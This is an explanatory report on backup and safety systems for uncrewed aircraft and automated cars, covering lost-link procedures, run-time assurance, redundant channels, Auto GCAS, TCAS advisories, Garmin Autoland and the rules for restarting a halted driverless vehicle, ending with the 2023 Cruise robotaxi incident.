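An uncrewed aircraft that has lost its link may signal this with transponder code 7400, but the code does not indicate which procedure the aircraft will follow. FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link* (2016), a notice to US controllers, tells them to look up the procedure in the aircraft's operating approval and make the arrangements it needs. George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology*, a project for the research organisation MITRE, found that manufacturers and operators used different procedures, which made the aircraft harder to predict.

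RTCA has since published standard procedures in DO-400. Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, compares them with the existing rules for crewed aircraft that lose radio contact. It notes that the FAA must still consider DO-400 before the document becomes official guidance.

When an uncrewed aircraft loses its link to the pilot, controllers need time to find the procedure and clear a path. Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues (2020) tested this with controllers in a simulator in *Validation of UAS Contingency En Route HITL Simulation*. They suggest that controllers receive the lost-link information within two minutes, and that the aircraft then wait at least four more minutes before turning. An aircraft at 250 knots would fly about 25 nautical miles in those six minutes. Turning for home immediately would save fuel but take away the controllers' time to prepare.

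The detour around a circling aircraft can be short. At 200 knots, an aeroplane turning at 3 degrees per second flies a circle with a radius of about one nautical mile. If controllers keep other aircraft five miles from that circle, they close a disc of airspace about 12 miles across at that height. An airliner routed through the middle would fly only about 1.2 extra miles if it started to turn 30 miles away, adding about ten seconds at 450 knots. It could also pass above or below. Near an airport, the same disc might cover the only approach to a runway, and every arrival would have to wait.

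En route, the demand on the controller's attention may therefore matter more than the extra distance. The controller has to redirect each aircraft, watch whether the drone keeps to its procedure, and plan for when it leaves the circle. IFATCA adds that remote pilots may respond to instructions more slowly even when the link is working. A delay seven seconds longer than usual leaves the controller seven seconds less to solve a conflict.

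NASA researchers have tried to measure the wider disruption. *Initial Assessment of LC2L Procedures* describes a simulation in which cargo aircraft lost their control links and flew to Fort Worth Alliance Airport in Texas among the recorded tracks of about 4,700 real flights. For each route, the researchers sent in 11 aircraft at ten-minute intervals and counted how many other aircraft each one came too close to. Because the recorded flights could not move out of the way, the count is a better guide to how many conflicts controllers would have to resolve than to how many near misses would occur.

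The total burden also depends on how often links fail. At an assumed rate of one failure per 1,000 flight hours, an operator flying 500 hours a year would have one failure every two years. A national fleet flying 10,000 hours a day would have ten a day, and controllers could no longer treat each one as exceptional.

### Rules for flights beyond the pilot's sight

In August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, a set of rules for routine drone flights beyond visual line of sight, which currently require case-by-case permission. The White House has been reviewing the final rule since 10 July 2026, and the legal deadline for issuing it is 7 December, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. A Transportation Department official said in July that the final rule would closely resemble what was already public, FedScoop reported in *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls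 for speedy rules*.

As proposed, Part 108 would let automation do most of the flying. Instead of a conventional pilot, a flight coordinator would oversee the drone and could intervene. The coordinator would not normally have to approve each avoidance manoeuvre. This would remove most of the delay that NASA measured, but would make safety depend on the drone's own detection and decisions.

The proposal would also generally give drones right of way over crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position, except near airports, in the controlled airspace around busier airports and over the most densely populated areas. Many commenters objected that different rules in different places would confuse pilots, according to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (2026). The FAA reopened comments on right of way and detect-and-avoid for two weeks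 in January 2026. Another objection is that the pilot of a small aeroplane may not see a drone in time to give way to it.

Large uncrewed aircraft in US civil airspace still need individual authorisations and published notices, and sometimes a chase plane or reserved airspace, according to the FAA's manual for pilots, AIM (2023).

The European Union sorts drone operations by risk. Its "open" category covers drones under 25 kg that stay within the pilot's sight and below 400 feet. Flights out of sight fall into the "specific" category or, if the risk is highest, the "certified" category. Certified operations include carrying people or dangerous cargo. They require a licensed remote pilot, and IFATCA expects they will also need a detect-and-avoid system.

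## Letting a second automatic system take the decision

Remote pilots in NASA's experiments took roughly 8 to 42 seconds on average to respond to nearby traffic, and a pilot whose link is down cannot respond. A second automatic system on board can act within a few seconds and needs no radio link. Depending on the design, it overrides the main controller when danger is close, votes with other channels on which command to use, or takes over and finishes the journey.

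### A simple checker for a complex controller

Flight or driving software that uses neural networks may perform well but be too complex for engineers to prove safe. With *run-time assurance*, engineers leave the main controller unproven and verify a simpler system that can overrule it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitor that watches the vehicle and the main controller's commands, and a backup controller that replaces or changes a command when safety requires it. The main controller can also be a human pilot.

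The Boeing 777 has an arrangement of this kind, according to *Certified Control* (2021), a proposal for a safety architecture for automated cars. The airliner's main controller is complex and highly optimised. A secondary controller, based on the control laws of the older 747, keeps the aircraft within the limits of that simpler design. Engineers can then improve the main controller without repeating the proof of safety, because the proof concerns the secondary controller.

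ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) applies the idea mainly to uncrewed aircraft. It specifies four verified components: an input manager that rejects bad sensor data, a safety monitor that checks for misbehaviour, a recovery function that supplies safe commands, and a switch that connects either the recovery function or the main controller to the aircraft.

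The designer sets a limit that the aircraft must never cross and a trigger that comes before it. A drone that must stay below 400 feet might have its trigger at 370. If it climbs through 370 feet at 10 feet per second, the recovery function has three seconds to level it off. The monitor may automatically return control to the main software once that software behaves acceptably again. If the software never does, the recovery function keeps control.

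The system protects the aircraft only where two conditions hold together:

covered situations = situations the monitor can detect ∩ situations a recovery function can handle.

If the monitor can detect 95 per cent of dangerous situations and the recovery functions can handle 90 per cent, coverage is between 85 and 90 per cent, depending on how much the situations they miss overlap. ASTM requires designers to calculate this coverage and to use the system only within it.

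The monitor also has to act before the danger becomes unavoidable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not crashed yet, but no command can save it. A car is still safe only if

distance to the obstacle ≥ speed² ÷ (2 × braking deceleration).

At 50 km/h, with a backup controller that brakes at 6 m/s², that distance is about 16 metres. The check in *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) adds a margin by assuming that the main controller stays in charge for one more control interval before the backup takes over. If the interval is 0.1 seconds and the main controller could accelerate at 3 m/s² during it, the backup has to take over at about 18 metres. If the interval is 0.5 seconds, the distance grows to 27 metres. A longer interval therefore makes the backup interrupt more often, including in situations that the main controller would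 have handled.

The backup manoeuvre must end in a state that the vehicle can maintain. Hobbs and colleagues suggest a standstill in a safe location for cars and for aircraft that can land vertically, and a safe circle for aeroplanes. Run-time assurance may therefore end in the same kind of hold as a request for human help, and in both cases it matters how long the vehicle can stay there.

### Redundant channels and failures they share

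A channel is a complete set of sensors, computer and output. In this example, each channel has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during a one-hour flight.

With two channels, the system compares their outputs. If they differ, it usually cannot tell which is wrong, so it disconnects. The failure of either channel is enough to lose the function:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)² ≈ 2 in 10,000.

The extra channel doubles the chance of losing the function, but it protects against wrong commands, which get through only if both channels make the same mistake.

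Three channels can vote, and the system carries on with the two that agree. It loses the function only if at least two fail:

3 × 0.0001² = 3 in 100 million.

This result assumes that the channels fail independently. If 1 per cent of failures hit every channel at once, they add 0.01 × 0.0001, or 1 in a million, to the chance of failure. That is about 33 times the chance of two independent failures.

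| Channels | Chance of losing the function, independent failures only | With 1% of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two, disconnecting on disagreement | 2 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 |
| Three, voting | 3 in 100 million | About 1 in a million |
| Five, voting | 1 in 100 billion | About 1 in a million |

Going from three channels to five makes almost no difference when shared failures are included. A shared failure can also be worse than a loss, because channels that produce the same wrong output agree, so the system does not disconnect.

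Commercial aviation limits its most serious failures to about one in a billion flight hours, which Hobbs and colleagues give as the meaning of "extremely improbable". The three voting channels in this example would exceed that limit by a factor of 30 even if they failed independently, and shared failures raise the factor to about 1,000. To meet the limit, the designer would need channels that each fail less than once in 55,000 hours, and would have to make shared failures extremely rare.

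The 1 per cent is an assumption, and the true share would be hard to measure. To show that shared failures occur less than once in a million flight hours, a manufacturer would need about three million flight hours without one.

In the shared failure on Air France 447, ice probably blocked more than one speed probe at about the same time. An extra probe of the same type might well have iced up too. Software can also have shared failures. According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance*, a fault in a shared operating system can crash the safety controller or the module that decides when to use it, leaving the vehicle without that protection. Using different hardware, software and sensors in each channel makes such failures less likely, but it costs more and gives engineers more designs to verify.

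### Automatic landing after a fault

A two-channel landing system that disconnects when its channels disagree is fail-passive. After it disconnects, the pilots must land by hand or abandon the approach. A fail-operational system, such as one with three voting channels, can complete the landing after one channel fails.

If all channels are working 30 seconds before touchdown, each has about a 1 in 1.2 million chance of failing in that time. The fail-passive system would therefore disconnect in about one landing in 600,000. Two independent failures would defeat the fail-operational system in about one landing in 480 billion, but shared failures would defeat it in one landing in 120 million.

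These numbers do not account for the pilots taking over. If the pilots save 99 of every 100 landings in which the fail-passive system disconnects, one landing in 60 million ends badly, only twice the rate for the fail-operational system. But that success rate is a demanding assumption in fog at 50 feet, where the pilots have a few seconds to act and may see little of the runway.

The calculation also shows why the system's state before the approach matters. There is a 3 in 10,000 chance that one of the three channels will fail in the preceding hour. If one does, the remaining two can detect a further fault but cannot outvote the faulty channel, so the system becomes fail-passive. Pilots need to know about the failure before they begin an approach in fog.

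### The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of a fighter that is about to hit the ground. It rolls the wings level, pulls up and then returns control to the pilot. ASTM uses this type of system as a worked example of run-time assurance, treating the pilot as the main controller whose behaviour nobody can fully guarantee.

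The system finds its position by GPS and inertial navigation and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the system constantly calculates the path that a recovery would follow and intervenes when that path would hit the highest terrain ahead. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) describes this as recovering at the last instant. Pilots can therefore fly low on purpose without setting off the system, as long as the aircraft can still pull up in time.

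In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds, or more than 900 feet per second. His instructor radioed him three times to recover. At about the third call, Auto GCAS took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At that rate, even a conscious pilot who needed three seconds to react would have lost another 2,700 feet.

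| Evidence | Figure |
|---|---|
| Tests, completed in autumn 2010 | 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure |
| Start of service on the F-16 | Autumn 2014 |
| Fitted by 2016 | More than 600 F-16s |
| Saves by May 2016 | Four |
| Later total from Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer | Ten pilots and nine F-16s |

The figures for tests, fitted aircraft and early saves come from Air Combat Command, which operates most of the Air Force's fighters. Defence Blog reproduces the later total in an undated article. Before the system entered service, DefenceTalk published a forecast that it would save 14 aircraft and ten people over the F-16's remaining life. The number of people saved has already reached that forecast.

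With 1,670 successes and no failures, the true failure rate under the test conditions could still be as high as 3 ÷ 1,670, or about 1 in 560. That is reassuring for a system that acts only when a crash is otherwise imminent. The count of saves is weaker evidence, because someone has to judge that the pilot would not have pulled up in time. That is easy to judge when a student was unconscious, but harder when a pilot was distracted and might have looked up a second later.

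### How pilots and autopilots follow collision advisories

Most airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). When it predicts a possible collision, it issues a *resolution advisory*, an instruction such as "climb", "descend" or "level off". In the usual design, TCAS chooses the instruction automatically, but a pilot has to carry it out.

*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours, to check whether pilots followed TCAS resolution advisories. It examined 1,176 initial advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, including 144 of a type that radar data could not assess.

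They scored the rest in two ways. The strict method checks whether the aircraft has reached the vertical speed the advisory requires. The alternative allows five seconds for the pilot to react and then assumes an acceleration of 0.25 g.

| Advisories followed correctly | After 8 seconds | After 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Strict method | 37.9% | 55.1% |
| Method that allows for reaction time | 55.0% | 53.7% |

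For example, an aeroplane may be descending at 1,000 feet per minute when it receives a "climb" advisory. If the pilot responds as expected, it will be climbing at about 450 feet per minute after eight seconds. The advisory requires 1,500, so the response is too weak under the strict method but correct under the other. By 12 seconds the two methods give nearly the same result, so a little over half is probably the fairest estimate.

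Under the method that allows for reaction time, a further 31 per cent of pilots were moving in the right direction after eight seconds, but too weakly. For "climb" and "descend" advisories, no more than 33 per cent of responses were correct under either method. The radar data update only every four seconds and contain errors in vertical speed, so they are not enough to determine whether a particular pilot complied. Michalski and Drozdowski did not investigate why pilots failed to comply.

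Pilots report better compliance. In a survey of 3,800 pilots from 95 countries, summarised in EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA Not Followed*, respondents said they had not followed 15 per cent of advisories, most often because they could see the other aircraft. That explanation fits the radar data poorly, because above 29,000 feet, where pilots are less likely to see other traffic in time, responses to only four of 28 "climb" advisories met the strict standard after eight seconds.

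Airbus offers a function that has the autopilot fly the advisory. It arms itself at the preliminary traffic alert, and when the advisory comes, it aims for a vertical speed just inside the required range. Once the conflict is over, it guides the aircraft back towards the selected altitude. The pilots can take over at any time. In more than 130,000 A350 and A380 flights, crews kept the autopilot on in 91 per cent of advisories, according to Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts*. The function was active on only slightly more than 30 per cent of the A320 family and A330 fleet, though many of the other aircraft needed little more than activation.

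The 91 per cent and the 55 per cent are not directly comparable because they measure different things. The Airbus figure is the share of crews who left the autopilot on, and it does not show how accurately the aircraft flew the advisory. It may also rest on few events. The European data contain roughly one initial advisory per 7,200 flight hours. At that rate, 130,000 flights of an assumed eight hours each would produce about 145 initial advisories.

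A simulation provides better evidence that automatic response improves safety. *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA*, a 2011 study from SESAR, Europe's air traffic research programme, combined models of aircraft encounters, pilots' responses and altimeter errors. It found significant safety benefits if the autopilot responded within four seconds, whether half or all of the aircraft had automatic response. A faster response might also let designers delay the advisories by a few seconds, which would spare pilots some unnecessary ones.

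In an experiment at Georgia Tech, *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) found that pilots fully complied in 68 per cent of runs. Automatic response raised full compliance overall but greatly reduced compliance with "crossing climb" advisories, which send the aircraft through the other aircraft's altitude, possibly because pilots intervened when the autopilot seemed to be flying towards the danger.

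### A King Air that landed itself

Garmin's Autoland can take over an entire flight, choosing an airport, flying there and landing. A person on board can activate it, or it can activate itself.

Autoland's first reported use in a real emergency came on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop, was flying from Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said in a statement quoted by The Air Current that the aeroplane rapidly lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet, and that Autoland engaged automatically when the pressure fell below safe levels. The aeroplane then landed at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver.

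The FAA at first said only that the pilot had lost contact with air traffic control and that an emergency landing system had activated, according to ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025). The pilots were conscious. They put on oxygen masks and decided to leave the system engaged, according to heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*. Thurber (2025), in *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation*, quotes the operator's praise for their judgement and reports that the aeroplane flew on to Oklahoma City the next day at 11,000 feet.

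The event is good evidence that the system can complete a landing outside a test, but weaker evidence that it saved lives, because the pilots might have landed safely themselves. A single success also cannot establish reliability, since a system that failed half the time would still have a 50% chance of succeeding on its first use. According to King Air Magazine, the automation had been on this aircraft for only ten months, since February 2025.

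The pilots' decision is the most interesting part for the design of a hold, because they had time to put on their masks and think while the aeroplane was already flying to an airport. In the usual handover, a pilot has to take control before diagnosing the problem.

### Fallback computers and checkers in cars

A car's fallback system has an easier job than Autoland because it normally only has to stop the car. *Certified Control* describes a general pattern, called the Simplex architecture, in which two controllers run side by side. One aims for high performance and may use neural networks. The other uses conservative, carefully verified technology and takes over at the limit of the situations it can still recover from.

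Designers have to choose how much the fallback can do. A system that can only brake in a straight line is simple and easy to verify, but it leaves the car stopped in its lane. A fallback that can reach the shoulder needs working steering and a way to detect vehicles beside and behind the car. If it relies on the main computer for these, a fault there may disable both systems. A separate set of sensors avoids this but adds cost and complexity.

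The fallback also has to be working when the car needs it. In a hypothetical car, the main computer fails once in 10,000 hours and the fallback once in 1,000. If the car tests the fallback only at the start of a ten-hour shift, the fallback will already be broken in about 0.5 per cent of main-computer failures, leaving the car with no controller about once in two million hours. If the car tests the fallback every minute and needs it for 15 seconds to stop, it will be left with no controller about once in 800 million hours. But if just 1 per cent of main-computer failures came from a fault that disabled both computers, this would happen about once in a million hours.

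*Certified Control* presents a design argument, and a developer's description of a second computer explains only what it should do. Evidence that such a fallback works would be a record of how many faults engineers introduced on test drives, how many times the fallback stopped the car, and where it stopped. The Air Force published something close to this for Auto GCAS, reporting 1,670 recoveries. A record for cars should count stops in traffic lanes separately, because a car that has stopped may still be standing in traffic, as the robotaxis were on Wuhan's elevated ring road.

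### Wrong interventions, shared blind spots and the power to override

A second system can itself cause an accident, as happened when a false reading from a single sensor activated MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX. Any checker that can overrule the main controller based on one sensor has the same weakness.

Some collision advisories may be unnecessary. In the European radar study, 65 per cent of the initial advisories were instructions to level off. TCAS typically issues these when an aircraft climbs or descends quickly towards its assigned altitude while another flies at the next level. The crew was usually about to level off anyway, but TCAS predicts from the current path and does not use the assigned altitude. Many of these advisories were therefore probably avoidable, though some will have gone to crews that were about to overshoot. Olszta and Olson note in *Characterization and Analysis of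 Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution Advisories* that some aviation organisations want fewer advisories where the aircraft are at a normal and safe vertical distance.

Airbus has dealt with part of the problem by having the autopilot slow its climb or descent after the preliminary alert, so that no advisory is needed. Auto GCAS waits until the last moment to intervene, which limits unnecessary interventions but leaves a smaller margin if its map or position is wrong. ASTM advises designers to set an acceptable false-alarm rate, without specifying one, and to prevent rapid switching between controllers.

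A pilot who can override the system can stop its wrong interventions, but may also stop correct ones. In this example with assumed figures, the system prevents one crash for every 100 times it intervenes wrongly, and 2 per cent of the wrong interventions cause a crash unless the pilot overrides them.

| How pilots use the override | Crashes prevented | Crashes caused | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
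| No override available | 1 | 2 | 1 more crash |
| On 90% of wrong and 10% of correct interventions | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 fewer |
| On 90% of wrong and 50% of correct interventions | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 fewer |

The override makes a harmful system useful, even if pilots wrongly cancel half of the correct interventions. But a system with no override and ten wrong interventions instead of 100 would do slightly better, preventing one crash and causing 0.2.

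Auto GCAS has an override, which suits the system particularly well because an unconscious pilot, who needs the protection most, cannot use it. A pilot who is awake but wrong about which way is up could still cancel a correct recovery.

A pilot's override does little about the checker's blind spots, because the pilot may not know that the checker has missed something. Suppose the main controller heads into danger once in 1,000 hours and the checker misses 1 per cent of those cases. An unprotected danger then arises once in 100,000 hours. Now suppose 10 per cent of the dangers are invisible to both systems, for instance because both use the same camera, and the checker still catches 99 per cent of the rest. An unprotected danger then arises about once in 9,200 hours, roughly 11 times as often.

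A checker can also be out of operation or running in a limited mode. Michalski and Drozdowski found that TCAS was not operating on 1.4 per cent of 122,068 airline flights over 14 days, and that on another 0.6 per cent it was in a mode that gives alerts but no advisories. Some of these aircraft had permission to fly with the equipment out of service, but in other cases the crew had probably selected the wrong mode without noticing. A driverless car has no crew who might notice such a problem, so it has to test its checker before setting off and stay parked if the test fails.

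## Checking and authorising the restart

A driverless car that fails a check before its journey can stay parked, but one that has halted on the road may be at greater risk the longer it waits. A person or a second system therefore has to decide whether and how it moves again. Kröger and Brettin found that EU, German, Swiss and US rules cover the stop but leave the details of the restart largely open.

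### The order of the checks

The restart decision has six steps:

1. Identify why the vehicle stopped.
2. Confirm that the cause has gone.
3. Check the vehicle and its surroundings, including the space close to it and underneath it.
4. Choose whether to stay, rejoin traffic or creep to a better place.
5. Authorise the movement.
6. Monitor the vehicle as it moves off.

An operator needs to know why a vehicle stopped to judge whether it can safely continue. Suppose a car stops because its lidar reports a fault, and the warning disappears five minutes later. If rain has washed dirt off the sensor, the car can probably continue. If a connector is loose, the warning may return when the car is travelling at full speed. An operator who sees only that the warning has gone cannot tell these cases apart.

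The surroundings need a separate check because they can change during the hold. A passenger may have got out to see what was wrong, or another car may have parked close behind. If a remote operator is part of the safety design, the European Commission's 2022 regulation requires cameras that cover the cabin and the area around the vehicle. But the operator is then relying on equipment in a car that has just failed. Kröger and Brettin note that the operator may need other sources of information, such as technical services or the passengers.

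*Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* describes the steps an operator follows on screen when a car cannot interpret a situation. The operator clicks "Accept", becoming responsible for the incident, and then sees the camera pictures, vehicle details and a map. The screen also shows the question "Can vehicle proceed?" After the operator clicks yes, the software opens a window for checking the prerequisites, marks the task as completed and makes a log entry. Showing the prerequisites before the question would be safer, because an operator who has already clicked yes may treat them as a formality.

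That sequence also ends without anyone watching the car move off. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) proposes more supervision. At the start of service, the operator and the car connect and test the connection, and the car waits for the operator to authorise the drive. After that, no operator normally monitors the car, but a supervisor oversees the whole fleet. If the supervisor notices unexpected behaviour that the car has not reported, an operator reconnects.

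Watching every restart would be expensive, because an operator who spends 30 seconds answering a request and another 30 watching the car leave can handle only half as many requests. A company could limit the extra supervision to restarts after faults and collisions, where a mistaken diagnosis is most dangerous.

### A scenario tree for a power failure

Kröger and Brettin used *scenario trees* to work out what an operator might face after a halt. A tree starts with one cause, such as a failure of the car's internal power supply, and branches at a series of yes-or-no questions until each branch reaches an outcome. The table contains a simplified tree for a power failure, which follows their method but uses example questions and does not reproduce their diagram.

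| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Do the radio and cameras still work? | Go to question 2 | Send a crew and contact the passengers another way |
| 2. Has someone found the cause and confirmed that full power is back? | Check the surroundings, then consider rejoining traffic | Go to question 3 |
| 3. Is the car in an acceptable place to wait? | Stay there until a crew arrives | Go to question 4 |
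| 4. Can the remaining power supply the steering and brakes as far as a better place? | Check the surroundings, then creep there | Stay, warn other traffic and send a crew urgently |

Suppose the main supply fails on a motorway and the car stops in its lane. The backup supply still powers the radio and cameras, so the operator can see the scene. The car can't rejoin traffic because nobody has found the cause of the failure, and a motorway lane is a bad place to wait. The shoulder is 50 metres away, which would take 30 seconds at 6 km/h, and the backup can run the steering for ten more minutes. The car can therefore creep to the shoulder if the way is clear.

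This tree has only five outcomes because most answers end the questioning early. If every answer led to another question, ten questions would produce 2¹⁰ (1,024) sequences of answers. Kröger and Brettin had to make many assumptions to keep their trees manageable, and they take the number of assumptions as a sign of how complicated the operator's task is.

Their evidence comes from expert judgement, with no field data. They developed trees for five of their nearly 30 reasons for stopping, in two brainstorming sessions with at most eight participants. The branches have no probabilities, so designers can use the trees to find situations they have overlooked, but not to estimate how often those situations occur.

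In most of the cases Kröger and Brettin examined, the car could safely start its minimal risk manoeuvre and reach a stop. In some, however, it would have carried on driving outside its design conditions or in breach of traffic rules, so they asked whether cars need continuous outside monitoring. Many sequences ended with the car temporarily returning to traffic, sometimes with partly defective automation, because moving was less risky than staying. An operator who sends out a car with a known fault has to accept responsibility for doing so.

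### Staying, creeping or rejoining traffic

Assigning numbers to each branch of the decision would help the operator choose. In this example, a car is stopped in a traffic lane and a recovery crew will arrive in 40 minutes. All figures are assumed.

| Situation | Crash risk |
|---|---|
| Waiting in the lane | 1 in a million per minute |
| Waiting on the shoulder | 1 in 10 million per minute |
| Creeping to the shoulder | 5 in a million for the whole move |
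| Waiting in a worse position after a failed move | 10 in a million per minute |

Staying in the lane adds a risk of 40 in a million. A successful move adds five for the movement and four for the wait on the shoulder, or nine in total. But the move could fail. Kröger and Brettin warn that the operator might lose the connection partway, or that the faulty car might swerve into a faster lane. If *p* is the chance of ending up in the worse position, the risk of trying to move, in crashes per million, is

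5 + 4 × (1 − *p*) + 400 × *p*.

This is lower than 40 as long as *p* is below about 8 per cent. If the crew could arrive in five minutes, staying would add only five in a million, the same as the movement alone, so the car should stay put. The operator therefore needs to know when the crew will arrive before deciding whether to move a damaged car.

Even when the car is working properly, rejoining traffic is a separate decision. Kröger and Brettin point out that other drivers expect a stationary car to stay put, so moving off can confuse them and add to the danger of joining fast traffic from a standstill. In some cases staying and moving both carry an unacceptable risk, which Kröger and Brettin warn may cause legal problems for the operator.

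### Who may authorise the restart

The rules differ most on whether a person has to be involved.

| Rules | Who can release the vehicle | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | The system's self-checks, an operator, or both | The cause of the stop has gone |
| ISO 23793-1:2024 | Always involves a person | Human interaction with the system |
| German law | A remote operator, together with the system | The operator assesses the situation and checks the manoeuvre |
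| Swiss law | An operator, together with the system | The operator checks the manoeuvre |
| UN Regulation 157 | The driver | Manual input to move off, then an engine restart to reactivate the system |

Point 5.3 of Annex II to the European Commission's regulation lets a vehicle leave the minimal risk condition only after self-checks "or/and" an operator confirm that the cause is no longer present. Point 2.1.5 uses the same "or/and" wording for confirming the vehicle's "safe operational state" after a traffic accident. A manufacturer can therefore design a car that restarts after self-checks alone in either case.

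EU law does not let the operator drive the car. While it is at a standstill, the operator can confirm a manoeuvre that the system proposes or, after a minimal risk manoeuvre, request the slow move to a better place. This request is hard to reconcile with point 5.3, because an operator would mainly use it while the cause of the stop is still present. The most sensible reading, though the text does not state it, is that the slow move counts as improving the stop and point 5.3 governs the return to normal driving.

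The regulation also allows a person on the scene to move the car manually at up to 6 km/h, using a remote control from no more than ten metres away with the car in direct view. Unless a fault prevents it, the automation must keep checking for obstacles and help the person stop the car before it hits one.

According to Kröger and Brettin, the ISO standard always requires human interaction with the system to resume operation after a minimal risk condition. A car that restarts on the basis of its self-checks could therefore satisfy the EU's release rule but not the standard. However, the interaction can be minimal, since pressing "continue" without looking at the cameras counts.

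German law gives more of this work to a person, a remote operator called the *Technische Aufsicht* (technical supervision). An ordinance requires the operator to assess the situation after a minimal risk manoeuvre, according to Brettin and colleagues. The car proposes one or more ways back into traffic, and the operator can accept one or refuse. If the car requests an alternative, the operator must suggest one, and the car carries it out only if its own system accepts it.

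It is less clear when the German duty applies. The Road Traffic Act requires a minimal risk manoeuvre at a "system limit", after certain faults and at the edge of the operating range. Brettin and colleagues note that a car requesting help may be in one of these states, depending on how one interprets them. A taxi waiting for confirmation at a dark traffic signal could therefore count as being at a system limit or as receiving ordinary assistance. According to the Bundestag, the German bill presented the national rules as an interim solution until the EU harmonised its own.

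Swiss operators also check and accept the car's proposals. If the automation cannot move the car, only a driver at the scene may do so. This avoids losing a remote connection while the car is halfway across a lane, but the car has to wait for a driver to arrive.

UN Regulation 157 applies to cars with a driver on board, so it can use a simpler rule. Once the car has stopped itself, it must not move away without manual input, and the driver can reactivate the system only after restarting the engine. The rule prevents a sleeping driver's car from setting off again by itself, but it does not require anyone to diagnose the original fault.

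### One confirmation or two

Cars restart wrongly much more often if either the self-checks or the operator can clear them than if both must. Suppose the self-checks and the operator each clear 2 per cent of cars that should stay and refuse 5 per cent of cars that could safely go.

| Confirmation required | Cars wrongly released | Cars needlessly held |
|---|---|---|
| One, from either the system or the operator alone | 2% | 5% |
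| Either of two, whichever clears the car | 4% | 0.25% |
| Both, with independent errors | 0.04% | 9.75% |
| Both, with half of wrong clearances shared | 1% | 9.75% |

Requiring both the car and the operator to confirm a restart reduces wrong releases by a factor of 50 if their errors are independent, but it nearly doubles needless holds. Their errors are unlikely to be independent if the operator sees only what the car's sensors detect. If half of the wrong clearances have a shared cause, such as an object the camera missed, the second confirmation only halves the number of wrong releases.

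Manufacturers should give the operator information the software has not interpreted. A raw camera picture is more useful than a diagram of the objects the software has recognised, because an object the software missed will not appear in the diagram.

### The UN rules adopted in June 2026

The UN rules for automated driving systems can enter into force at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, because they are still in their six-month objection period. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave their start date as roughly a month after adoption, but the United Nations treaty notice is more reliable. Until the rules enter into force, the text is "draft" Regulation No. 185. Countries may also accept the regulation but delay applying it.

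A separate global technical regulation covers countries that work under a different UN agreement, including the United States. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, has invited comments on it in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

The new rules depend less on fixed tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its monitoring of cars in service and its *safety case*, a documented argument that the system is safe enough. This description comes from a session report reproduced with GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. A manufacturer whose cars restart after checking themselves would therefore have to convince the authority that those checks are good enough. The authority could reasonably expect evidence from tests with deliberately introduced faults and staged collisions, as well as from normal driving.

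According to proposed guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the performance requirements determine when a car must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how it gets there or what state it ends in. In a proposal to revise the reporting rules, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, SAE notes that the draft does not require manufacturers to report conflicts while a car is in that condition. If the final text doesn't either, a car that stops correctly and then nearly hits someone might not appear in the reports on failed stops.

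### The Cruise car that moved again after a collision

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (six metres) at up to roughly 7 mph (11 km/h). She was seriously injured.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause, and published their findings in January 2024. Exponent concluded that the software had wrongly identified the collision as a side impact and therefore commanded the car to pull out of traffic instead of staying where it was. One of the car's side cameras showed the woman's lower legs, but the software did not classify or track her. Exponent thought an attentive human driver would have noticed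 the impact and investigated before driving on.

The failure began at the first step of the restart, which was to identify what had happened. The car could have passed a self-check of its brakes, steering and computers, because the danger was a person beneath it. The restart lacked a search of the space around and under the vehicle, with an instruction to stay put if the result was uncertain.

The EU's accident rule probably would not have prevented this. Point 2.1.5 blocks the return to normal operation until someone or something confirms that the vehicle is safe, but it also requires the system to aim for a minimal risk manoeuvre after an accident. The Cruise car was moving to a better stopping place when it dragged the woman. A speed limit of 6 km/h would not have protected her either.

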